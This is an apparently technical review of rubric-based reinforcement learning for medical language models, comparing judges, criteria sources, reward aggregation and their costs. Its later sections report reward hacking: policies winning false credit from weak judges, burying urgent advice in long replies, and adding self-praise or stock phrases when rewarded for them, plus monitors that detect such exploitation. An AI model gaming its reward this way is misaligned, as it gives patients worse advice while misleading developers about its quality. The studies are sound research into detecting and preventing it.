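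In one case study, a woman had severe mood swings a month after giving birth. The starting model reassured her but never raised the risk of self-harm. The trained policy kept the supportive tone and told her to contact emergency services if she had thoughts of harming herself or others.

The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The results above involved restarts. Single training runs, scored by a different judge, reached 20.2, 25.9 and 30.2 for the three amounts of data. On a subset of 200 Hard cases, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the smallest ORBIT model improved by only 11.1 points (95% interval 6.8 to 15.2), compared with 20.5 on the full set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this difference but do not explain it.

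Much of the gain was possible without reinforcement learning. When the researchers fine-tuned the starting model to imitate Baichuan-M2's replies to the same consultations, it gained 6.3 points on the 200 cases. ORBIT scored 4.7 points higher than this imitation-trained model, with an interval from −1.2 to 10.5, so the difference could be due to chance. The imitation-trained model also benefited indirectly from rubrics, because Baichuan had used them to train Baichuan-M2.

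Light imitation before ORBIT's reinforcement learning raised the final score from 20.2 to 25.2, but stronger imitation left it at 20.3. After the stronger imitation, more than 72% of the policy's replies to one emergency case during reinforcement learning followed the same template, so GRPO had few differences to learn from.

Communication got worse in every version. Wang and colleagues describe a "slight decline" of 8.2 points in the main text, but their appendix shows that this figure comes from the 200-case subset, where the score fell from 53.8 to 45.6. On all 1,000 cases, it fell by 12.2 points, from 57.5 to 45.3. They blame the decline on criteria that penalise omissions and false reassurance, which push the policy towards longer, more defensive replies. They consider the decline acceptable because the policy misses fewer warning signs.

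### How much the judge matters

The researchers trained the same policy with four judges to test the judge's influence. GPT-OSS-120B graded the results, so the scores in this table cannot be compared with those above. Kappa measures each training judge's agreement with GPT-4.1 on individual criteria.

| Judge used in training | Kappa with GPT-4.1 | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 7.2 |
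| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own starting model) | 0.235 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.465 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.415 | 17.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.585 | 17.2 |

Training with even a weak judge nearly doubled the policy's score. Each reward combines about 12 verdicts, so a judge that makes scattered errors can still favour the better replies on average. Larger Qwen judges produced better policies, but closer agreement with GPT-4.1 did not always help. Qwen3-30B produced a better policy than Qwen3-8B despite agreeing less with GPT-4.1. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-20B received only 140 updates, against 200 for the others, so its result may understate that judge's value.

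A physician also marked 60 cases chosen from those on which the language models disagreed most. GPT-OSS-120B matched the physician on 79.6% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.578. The two Japanese physicians in the study by Hisada and colleagues agreed with each other to a similar degree, with a kappa of 0.51, although they judged different material. This supports using GPT-OSS-120B as a grader, but the rewards for ORBIT's main results came from Qwen3-30B, which agreed with GPT-4.1 far less.

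The same physician considered 90.7% of the generated criteria clinically meaningful. If that proportion is the same in the training data, the average consultation has about one criterion that rewards or penalises something of no clinical value.

### Where the criteria come from

The physicians' examples made a large difference. The policy scored 17.9 with them, but only 10.7 when DeepSeek-R1 wrote criteria without any retrieved examples. Without examples, the model tended to reuse general criteria, such as one asking for clear and concise language, and rewarding clear language does little to teach a policy when to send someone to hospital. About 1.3% of the criteria written without examples had a near-duplicate in another case, compared with 0.08% of those based on retrieved examples.

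The choice of model mattered just as much. Criteria from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro led to scores of about 20, while those from GPT-5-Chat led to only 12.3. Wang and colleagues read GPT-5-Chat's criteria and found that it tended not to describe dangerous mistakes, such as recommending anti-inflammatory painkillers to someone with suspected stomach bleeding, which they attribute to its safety training. As a result, its rubrics had few penalties and could not separate a safe reply from a harmful one.

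Removing easy criteria or easy consultations did not improve the score, which was 20.2 without filtering and between 14.5 and 19.9 with it, though some of the filtered versions trained for fewer updates. Criteria distinguish replies best when about half the replies meet them, and the stricter filters removed many such criteria. Filtering did shorten training and keep replies from growing as long.

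### Does ORBIT avoid costly supervision?

As Wang and colleagues say, ORBIT needs no new task-specific annotation and no separate medical reward model, but it searches for examples in roughly 4,000 rubrics that physicians wrote. At the $29.50 per rubric that Shah and colleagues report, these would cost about $118,000. ORBIT gets them free because OpenAI published them. Wang and colleagues' estimate of $50 per 1,000 generated criteria, or about $1,250 for all 25,020, does not include the physicians' work.

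They also tried replacing the physicians' examples with examples from several language models, filtered by pairwise comparison. After 140 updates, the policy trained with these examples scored 15.6, compared with 15.3 with physicians' examples. Physicians' criteria are therefore not strictly necessary, but the substitute costs an estimated $4,000 per 1,000 criteria, or about $100,000 for 25,020 criteria, which is almost as much as the physicians' rubrics.

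The physicians' examples also come from the benchmark that ORBIT uses for its main test. The Hard cases are part of the same 5,000 conversations, and the same group of physicians wrote their criteria. A policy trained on imitations of the other criteria may therefore learn these physicians' habits as well as better medicine.

Wang and colleagues reply that they excluded every Hard case from the examples. They also found that the example conversations rarely resembled Hard ones. The criteria overlapped much more, because HealthBench reuses certain templates, but an example seldom closely matched a Hard case in both conversation and criteria. This makes direct leakage of test cases unlikely. They accept that their result shows generalisation to new prompts within a shared rubric framework, not to entirely new kinds of criteria.

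### Rubrics against reward models

ORBIT's appendices do not include a comparison with a learned reward model either. The experiments vary the judge, the criteria, the training data and the starting policy. They show that a rubric and a judge can replace a reward model, but not that this works better or costs less.

*Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train a reward model. Language models wrote medical questions, criteria and answers of varying quality, and a strong judge scored each answer on several dimensions, such as accuracy and triage. For each dimension, the researchers selected a good, a middling and a poor answer.

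The reward model takes a description of the dimension, the question and the answer as input. It encodes each answer as a vector and learns to place better answers further along a direction that represents the dimension. The training loss applies the Bradley–Terry formula to those positions. A second loss term adds a penalty when a better answer lies further from that direction than a worse one.

Jin and colleagues, who work for a medical data company in Shanghai, report 44.7 on HealthBench-Hard for a policy based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. ORBIT's best score is 37.3, but its policy is much smaller, so we cannot tell from these scores which reward works better. The results still weaken the argument that reward models require expensive expert labels, because a language model scored the training answers, but distribution shift remains a problem.

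### Reusing a short list of criteria

ORBIT writes new criteria for every consultation. Yang and colleagues at the health company Optum instead reduced HealthBench's criteria for health data tasks, such as writing up notes or interpreting test results, to a list of 29. They grouped criteria with similar meanings, then two experts corrected the groups and checked 500 of the assignments, about a tenth of the total. This took several weeks, though it drew on earlier work by HealthBench's physicians.

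The 29 criteria for a reply include not inventing clinical information and recommending appropriate follow-up. For each conversation, a language model rates every criterion's relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps only the most relevant, 11.5 on average. A met criterion adds one point if it describes good behaviour and subtracts one if it describes a mistake, and the reward is the average.

Selecting the relevant criteria was essential. On unseen health data conversations, Qwen3-8B scored 34.5 with selected criteria and 5.1 with all 29. It scored 32.1 with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each conversation, and 27.8 with a single general instruction. Health-SCORE also performed nearly as well as training on the physicians' original criteria.

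A more demanding test used the researchers' English translation of CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark of safety and effectiveness with its own questions and criteria. Health-SCORE gave the best results for both the 8- and 32-billion-parameter policies. This is better evidence of generalisation than ORBIT's results on HealthBench-Hard, because the test criteria came from outside HealthBench.

However, Health-SCORE also puts the selected criteria in the policy's prompt, so some of the improvement may come from telling the policy what to include. Adding criteria to GPT-5's prompt, without any training, raised its score for context awareness on the health data tasks from 22.5 to 49.7 and its score for communication from 54.2 to 65.2. A developer should therefore try adding criteria to the prompt before paying for reinforcement learning.

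Reusable criteria are also less precise. One of the 29 criteria rewards a reply for suggesting that the user consult a healthcare provider. If the man says the tightness woke him last night, "mention it to your doctor" could meet this criterion even though he needs an ambulance. Another criterion covers urgent action, but it carries the same weight as one about formatting.

### Keeping only what three models agree on

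A single model can write a wrong criterion, and every reply to that prompt will then be scored against it. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by having GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removes those with errors and groups the rest by meaning. ConRub-Med keeps only the criteria that all three models proposed, up to ten per prompt, then adds two general criteria on factual correctness and appropriateness.

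Two medical experts rated 136 criteria from this process and 136 from a single model, without knowing which were which. Both found 99.3% of the agreed criteria clinically relevant, compared with 86.0% and 86.8% of the single model's criteria. The test covered only 17 questions. Requiring agreement among models also cannot remove errors that all three share, and it can remove a good criterion that only one model produced, which might cover the unusual warning sign that matters most.

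ConRub-Med also changes how the judge scores each criterion. An ordinary yes-or-no judge gives a reply 0 whether it omits a point or gets it wrong. ConRub-Med awards 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. If a criterion requires the reply to say how soon the man should see a doctor, "this week" earns 1, giving no timeframe earns 0 and "at your next yearly check-up" earns −1. This lets the model write only positive criteria, without predicting every possible mistake.

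A third change applies when all eight replies to a prompt get the same reward. A judge then compares them in four pairs, reading each pair in both orders. If it picks the same reply both times, training makes that reply more likely and the other less likely.

The researchers added these changes one at a time to the starting model ORBIT used. The table shows HealthBench-Hard scores and accuracy on IFEval, a general test of whether a model follows precise instructions.

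| Training reward | HealthBench-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 6.3 | 87.3 |
| Criteria from one model | 23.6–26.0 | 80.6–82.8 |
| Criteria that all three models proposed | 32.7 | 45.3 |
| With scores for correct, missing and wrong | 36.4 | 44.4 |
| With comparisons to break ties | 39.0 | 74.7 |

The final score is slightly above ORBIT's 37.3, with 5,166 training prompts instead of 28,000 and no physician-written examples. Zhu and colleagues found no duplicates of HealthBench-Hard questions in their training set. A policy can evidently do well on this test without being trained on imitations of its physicians' criteria, so it is less likely that ORBIT's gains came only from copying the style of those criteria. However, the supervision still came from expensive commercial models, and one of them, GPT-5 Mini, scored 37.7 on the same test.

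The IFEval scores are a reason for caution. Accuracy fell by 35 to 38 points when Zhu and colleagues switched from one model's criteria to the agreed ones, then rose by 30 when they added the tie-breaking comparisons. Yet those comparisons changed the training signal for only 90 groups of replies, about 0.6% of the total, which seems unlikely to explain so large a recovery. They trained each version only once, so differences between training runs may account for much of the recovery, and perhaps for some of the smaller gains on HealthBench-Hard.

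### Turning many verdicts into one reward

Adding up points lets good features compensate for dangerous ones. In the earlier example, a reply that met all four positive criteria but told the man that the cause was probably harmless would score 21 out of 30. A reply that only told him to stop running and when to call an ambulance would score 18. The first reply scores higher even though it might persuade him to ignore the problem. Geng and colleagues avoid this with a safety penalty that outweighs everything else.

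Adding up points can also count the same thing twice. In HealthBench's case of the woman with mood swings, advising her to contact emergency services if she had thoughts of harm added 10 points, and failing to do so subtracted 10. The advice therefore made a difference of 20 points, twice the weight stated in either criterion, though this may be reasonable for a risk of suicide.

*Rubrics as Rewards* compares adding up weighted scores for each criterion with having the judge read the criteria and give one overall score. With an overall score, the judge can treat one dangerous sentence as decisive. But the developer can't see which criteria the judge relied on, and so loses one of the main advantages of a rubric.

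Zhang, Li and colleagues at Google (2026) organised more than 100 yes-or-no criteria into a tree, RubricsTree, for an assistant that answers questions about users' health data. Each branch divides its weight equally among the branches or criteria below it. If safety and communication each had half the weight, with five criteria under safety and two under communication, each safety criterion would count for 10% and each communication criterion for 25%. Nobody has to choose the weights by hand, but each criterion's weight then depends on how the experts divide a topic.

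RubricsTree's verdicts agreed well with those of six experts (kappa 0.787, compared with 0.431 for an earlier method based on general principles). Kappa here measures agreement on individual criteria, so it does not show that the weights are right. Using the tree as a training reward improved Qwen models' HealthBench scores by up to 66.7% in relative terms.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) sorted HealthBench's criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality, then trained on one class at a time instead of combining them all. During the accuracy stage, for example, only accuracy criteria affect the reward, so covering more topics cannot make up for errors.

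They argue that adding the classes together also weakens the training signal. A reply that is better on one class is often worse on another, so the combined rewards differ less. If the reward for every class has the same variance, they prove the following limit:

variance of combined reward < variance of one class × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × sum of squared weights)

Here ρ is the highest correlation between any two classes, and the weights add up to 1. With five equal weights and a ρ of 0.4, the combined reward has less than 52% of the variance of a single class. Lan and colleagues measured a variance of 0.10 for the combined reward and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes.

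The next table gives results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, after training on the other 4,000. Each score is on a scale from 0 to 1 and is the average of five training runs.

| Policy | All criteria combined | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains are small but appear at every size. Lower variance may not be the main reason for them, since GRPO's rescaling makes up for some of the difference. Training on one class at a time also gives the policy a clearer target, which could help even if the variance were the same.

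The order of the classes affected the results, so Lan and colleagues added a search for a good order. In medicine, the order could also affect safety. While the policy trains only on communication, a warm and clear reply can earn full reward even if it omits necessary advice to call an ambulance, and nothing in that stage penalises the policy for forgetting what it learned about emergencies.

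## How criteria-based rewards are exploited

A policy trained on written criteria can raise its score without giving better advice. This can happen when the judge marks a criterion as met when it is not. It can also happen when the rubric omits something important, because a reply can then meet every criterion and still be worse than a plainer one.

Suppose the man with the tight chest adds that it woke him last night. One reply reads, "This could be a heart attack. Call an ambulance now." Another is two pages long, with neat headings. It explains that a heart attack can cause tightness at rest, then covers reflux, asthma and muscle strain, the tests a hospital might run and the risk factors for heart disease. Its last line advises him to call an ambulance if the tightness becomes severe. The table scores both replies against six invented criteria.

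| Criterion | Points | Short reply | Long reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Names at least three other possible causes | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Describes the tests a hospital might run | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Lists risk factors for heart disease | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Uses headings or bullet points | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 33 | 16 | 23 |

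The long reply scores 0.70 and the short one 0.48, although only the short one tells him to get help at once. The rubric does not penalise burying urgent advice under background he did not ask for. If a careless judge credited the first criterion because the long reply mentions an ambulance, that reply would get a perfect score.

### Credit for criteria the reply does not meet

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two faults separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical prompts, each with its own rubric, and did the same with science prompts. In each subject, one policy learned from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. The panel played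 no part in training, so the researchers could use it to check what the training judge had credited:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not at the previous check, 25 updates earlier. If the newly credited criteria are worth 20 points and all three panel models reject criteria worth 13 of those points, the rate is 65%.

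With the weak judge, the rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. These figures cover only new credit, so they do not mean that most of a policy's total reward was false.

HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, served as an outside check. The starting model scored 21.4. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3 after 200 updates and fell to 27.7 by update 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge finished at 31.6. The paper's text says the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its earlier gain, but the paper's scores give 19%. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in much the same way, so using a more capable policy does not avoid the problem.

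Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36%, the reply met only part of the criterion, such as telling the man to call an ambulance but not telling him to avoid driving. In 35%, the reply only implied what the criterion required, or stated it without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, the reply covered a related point but not the one required. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions.

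ORBIT's training may have rewarded false credit, because its main judge was Qwen3-30B. Mahmoud and colleagues tested a model of that family and size, Qwen3-30B-A3B, before any training and found that it wrongly credited 37% of medical criteria, compared with 10% for GPT-4o-mini and 5% for GPT-OSS-120B. ORBIT's policy still scored much higher after training when GPT-4.1 graded it, possibly because GRPO cancels false credit given to all eight replies. GRPO does not cancel false credit given only to the longer replies.

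The panel can be wrong too. Its members scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", when compared with about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2, so it matched the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the 15% to 21% may therefore be ordinary disagreement between models.

### Higher scores, worse answers

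To look for faults in the rubrics themselves, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of models compare answers from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of medical prompts when it was given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when it wasn't. The table shows the panel's average ratings without a rubric, from 1 to 7, on the study's own medical prompts and on HealthBench.

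| Quality | Medical prompts, before | Medical prompts, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The HealthBench result is much milder. On the 718 prompts where the panel reached a majority both with and without the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 68% with the rubric but the untrained model on 57% without it. Safety ratings hardly changed on either set, so the main losses were in accuracy and ease of use.

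The rubrics help to explain the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded replies for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that replies met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. HealthBench gives about 76% of its weight to including content and 22% to avoiding faults, which may be why the decline there was smaller.

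The replies also grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters on the medical prompts. Longer replies contained more claims and therefore more false ones, but their reliability apparently stayed about the same, since satisfying more of the rubric was not associated with a higher share of false claims.

The comparison without a rubric is also biased. The panel was instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer, which is reasonable for medicine but favours the untrained model's shorter replies. No physicians compared the answers, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once.

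### Missing criteria or adding up points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes it to how the reward combines the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from the same collection, RubricHub, with the usual weighted sum of criteria as the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is whether the reply makes the right decision for this user, scored on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on.

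Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training and checked it every 50 steps, most of the fall in appropriateness had happened by the first few checks, including a drop from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

The trained policy answered the test message "My baby has a fever" with a 10,890-character reply. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

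The researchers' remedy is a protocol-level rubric, which groups the criteria by stage of the consultation. A language model does this once for each prompt, before training:

1. It sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining possible causes.
2. It rewrites each group as a short description of what a good reply achieves.
3. It adds a failure clause, such as "fails if it presents the situation as non-urgent".
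4. It gives the group the combined weight of its criteria.

During training, the judge passes a group only if the reply meets the whole description and the failure clause does not apply. The reward is the combined weight of the passed groups divided by the combined weight of all groups. The next table shows how this and other changes affected the four-billion-parameter policy. Each result for a trained policy is an average of three runs.

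| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, more weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewriting | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
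| Weighted sum plus an appropriateness criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Protocol-level rubric plus that criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

The protocol-level rubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, or 38%. In an eight-billion-parameter policy, it recovered about half of the loss. Shortening the replies alone recovered almost nothing, so their length was more a result of the problem than its cause.

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 points, which is good evidence that adding up points for separate criteria does harm. But keeping the weighted sum and adding one criterion, that the reply should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, also recovered 8.2 points. This supports Mahmoud and colleagues, who attribute the problem to what rubrics leave out. Both explanations seem right, and the two changes together recovered 61% of the loss. However, the added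 criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test, so its benefit may look larger here than it would elsewhere.

A single overall score did as well as the protocol-level rubric, without any regrouping, but it hides the separate verdicts.

Grouping only partly solves the problem, because points still add up across groups. One prompt in the study comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria became four groups, and the group for recognising the emergency is worth 59 of the 233 points. A reply that failed this group but passed the others would still score 0.75. In the example of the two chest replies, if the first two criteria formed one group and the other four formed another, the long reply would score 0.52 and the short one 0.48. The long reply would lose its lead only if the second group had a failure clause about burying urgent advice.

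Groups can also be too strict. In the car accident case, a reply that sent the patient straight to hospital would earn nothing from the emergency group if it did not tell them to avoid eating and drinking.

The measured damage depends on the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores above, agreed with physicians slightly less than the average physician did. When scored by a judge related to the one used in training, appropriateness fell by only 8 points under the weighted sum. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the protocol-trained policy above the untrained model in about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, while GPT-5.6-luna rated the untrained model higher in 80%. The new rubric is clearly better than the weighted sum, but the judges disagree on whether training with it produces better medical answers than no training.

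### Flaws planted on purpose

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which flaws a judge has or when the policy starts exploiting them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), a separate team from ORBIT's, added known flaws to the reward in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B with a normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, which was certain words, a warm tone, self-praise or a fixed format. They tested each feature on HealthBench conversations and on general instructions.

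The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. On HealthBench, it began to add reassuring closings at about step 68, stock phrases such as "feel free to ask" at step 91, and claims that its answer had met the user's needs at step 460, but it never adopted the fixed format. The table shows how the trained policies scored on HealthBench itself.

| Training reward | HealthBench |
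|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.8 |
| Rubric alone | 47.4 |
| Rubric and bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
| Rubric and bonus for a warm tone | 43.2 |
| Rubric and bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The policy exploited a flaw in the reward sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good answers. Self-praise appeared more often in bad answers, which may be why it took longest to spread. It also did the most damage, so a policy that looks sound after 400 steps may still get worse with more training.

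Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent to estimate from training logs when the exploitation began. The agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late answers to identify a likely change, then searched for the point where that change took hold. On the three HealthBench cases, its estimates were within seven training steps of the reference starting points. The average error over all six cases was 20 steps. The analysis cost about five cents per training run.

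A simpler monitor that read sampled steps one at a time missed all three medical cases. Comparing replies over time therefore seems to matter, because a friendly closing looks harmless in any single reply. But all six runs in this test contained exploitation, so the test does not measure how often the agent raises false alarms. Repeated phrases are also easier to detect than a gradual loss of urgency in medical advice.

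### Which remedies work

The table sets the main remedies beside the faults they address.

| Remedy | Fault | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | False credit | Much less exploitation, but the panel still preferred the untrained model without a rubric | More computing for every verdict |
| Several judges | False credit | No test as a training reward in these studies | Three times the grading with three judges |
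| Negative criteria and failure clauses | Omissions | Small gain from failure clauses | Writing them once per prompt |
| Grouped criteria | Points that compensate for omissions | 38% to about half of the lost appropriateness recovered | Rewriting once per prompt |
| Criteria revised during training | Omissions | No test in these studies | New criteria in every round |
| Physician spot checks | Both | No test in these studies | Physicians' time |

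Using a stronger judge is the best-supported remedy. In medicine, switching from the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, cut the fall in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the seven-point scale, as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the strong judge as substantially more expensive to run but give no price.

Adding judges may help less than choosing a better one. When Mahmoud and colleagues rejected a criterion only if all three models on their panel rejected it, agreement with medical experts was 80.5, no better than the best single model's 80.9. Using several judges during training could still offset errors specific to one judge but, as with an ensemble of reward models, would not correct errors they all share.

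The case for negative criteria is weaker than it sounds. Removing the failure clauses from protocol-level rubrics lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The removal was incomplete, so the true effect may be larger. The weighted sum that emphasised critical criteria also penalised needless tests, and it did not help. Penalties can work only for mistakes that someone has foreseen. However, ORBIT's poor results with rubrics that rarely mentioned dangerous errors suggest that omitting negative criteria is also harmful.

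Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training, as Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2025, so that new criteria can cover the policy's latest behaviour. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes fixing defects in the rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the rubric at each step, which makes it harder for the policy to rely on any one criterion.

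*Eat Your Precision* (2026) rewards precision as well as coverage of the rubric. Precision generally means the share of an answer's content that is wanted. On medical prompts, this change raised an F1 score that combines coverage and precision from 28.8% to 38.6%. Preference-based rewards were more precise than ordinary rubric rewards but covered much less, so going back to them would exchange one weakness for another.

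Another option is to stop training early. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. When that likelihood stops rising, the policy has stopped learning to meet the rubric's criteria. The likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the panel's rubric score in every main run, and measuring it requires no judge. However, with the strong judge it kept rising until training ended, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when grading without a rubric. This method can therefore detect a weak judge but not a poor rubric.

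Small spot checks by physicians could catch both faults. If physicians preferred the untrained model on 78% of prompts, as the panel did, 50 comparisons would be enough to detect that preference, since the sampling error would be at most 14 percentage points either way. Those comparisons would cost about $830 at ten minutes each and $100 an hour. Detecting smaller declines, such as the one on HealthBench, would take several hundred comparisons.

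In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the policy with the best appropriateness score was trained by supervised fine-tuning on published example answers, not by maximising a rubric reward. Fine-tuning raised its appropriateness to 66.3 and matched the coverage of the protocol-trained policy, but lowered its score on medical exam questions by 5.7 points. Each example was the best of six by rubric score, so the rubric still guided the training, but this training did not reward the policy for exploiting the rubric's flaws. The example answers may also have come from a stronger model, in which case much of the benefit came from imitating that model.

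### Compared with trained reward models

Overoptimisation looks similar with either kind of reward, and a KL penalty again helps mainly by limiting how much the policy changes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty of β = 0.04 restored appropriateness to 49.3 under the weighted sum, but coverage reached only 28.4, less than two points above the starting model.

A rubric's errors are easier to find before training, though. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, which is no more than noise, since paraphrasing changed it by 1.1. From these results, one could predict that the policy would name more items and take less care over its main advice.

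Developers can test a trained reward model with similar edits, as *RM-Bench* does, but they cannot tell from the scores which training pairs caused the error. Correcting it usually takes new comparisons and another round of training. With a rubric, a physician can read the criteria, see that none of them requires the urgent advice, and add one that does.

The medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed have about 26 criteria each, or roughly 324,000 across the 12,519 training prompts. At ten seconds per criterion, a physician would need 900 hours to read them all once. The policy is not given the rubrics, but by trying many replies to every prompt, it can find gaps in rubrics that no physician has checked.
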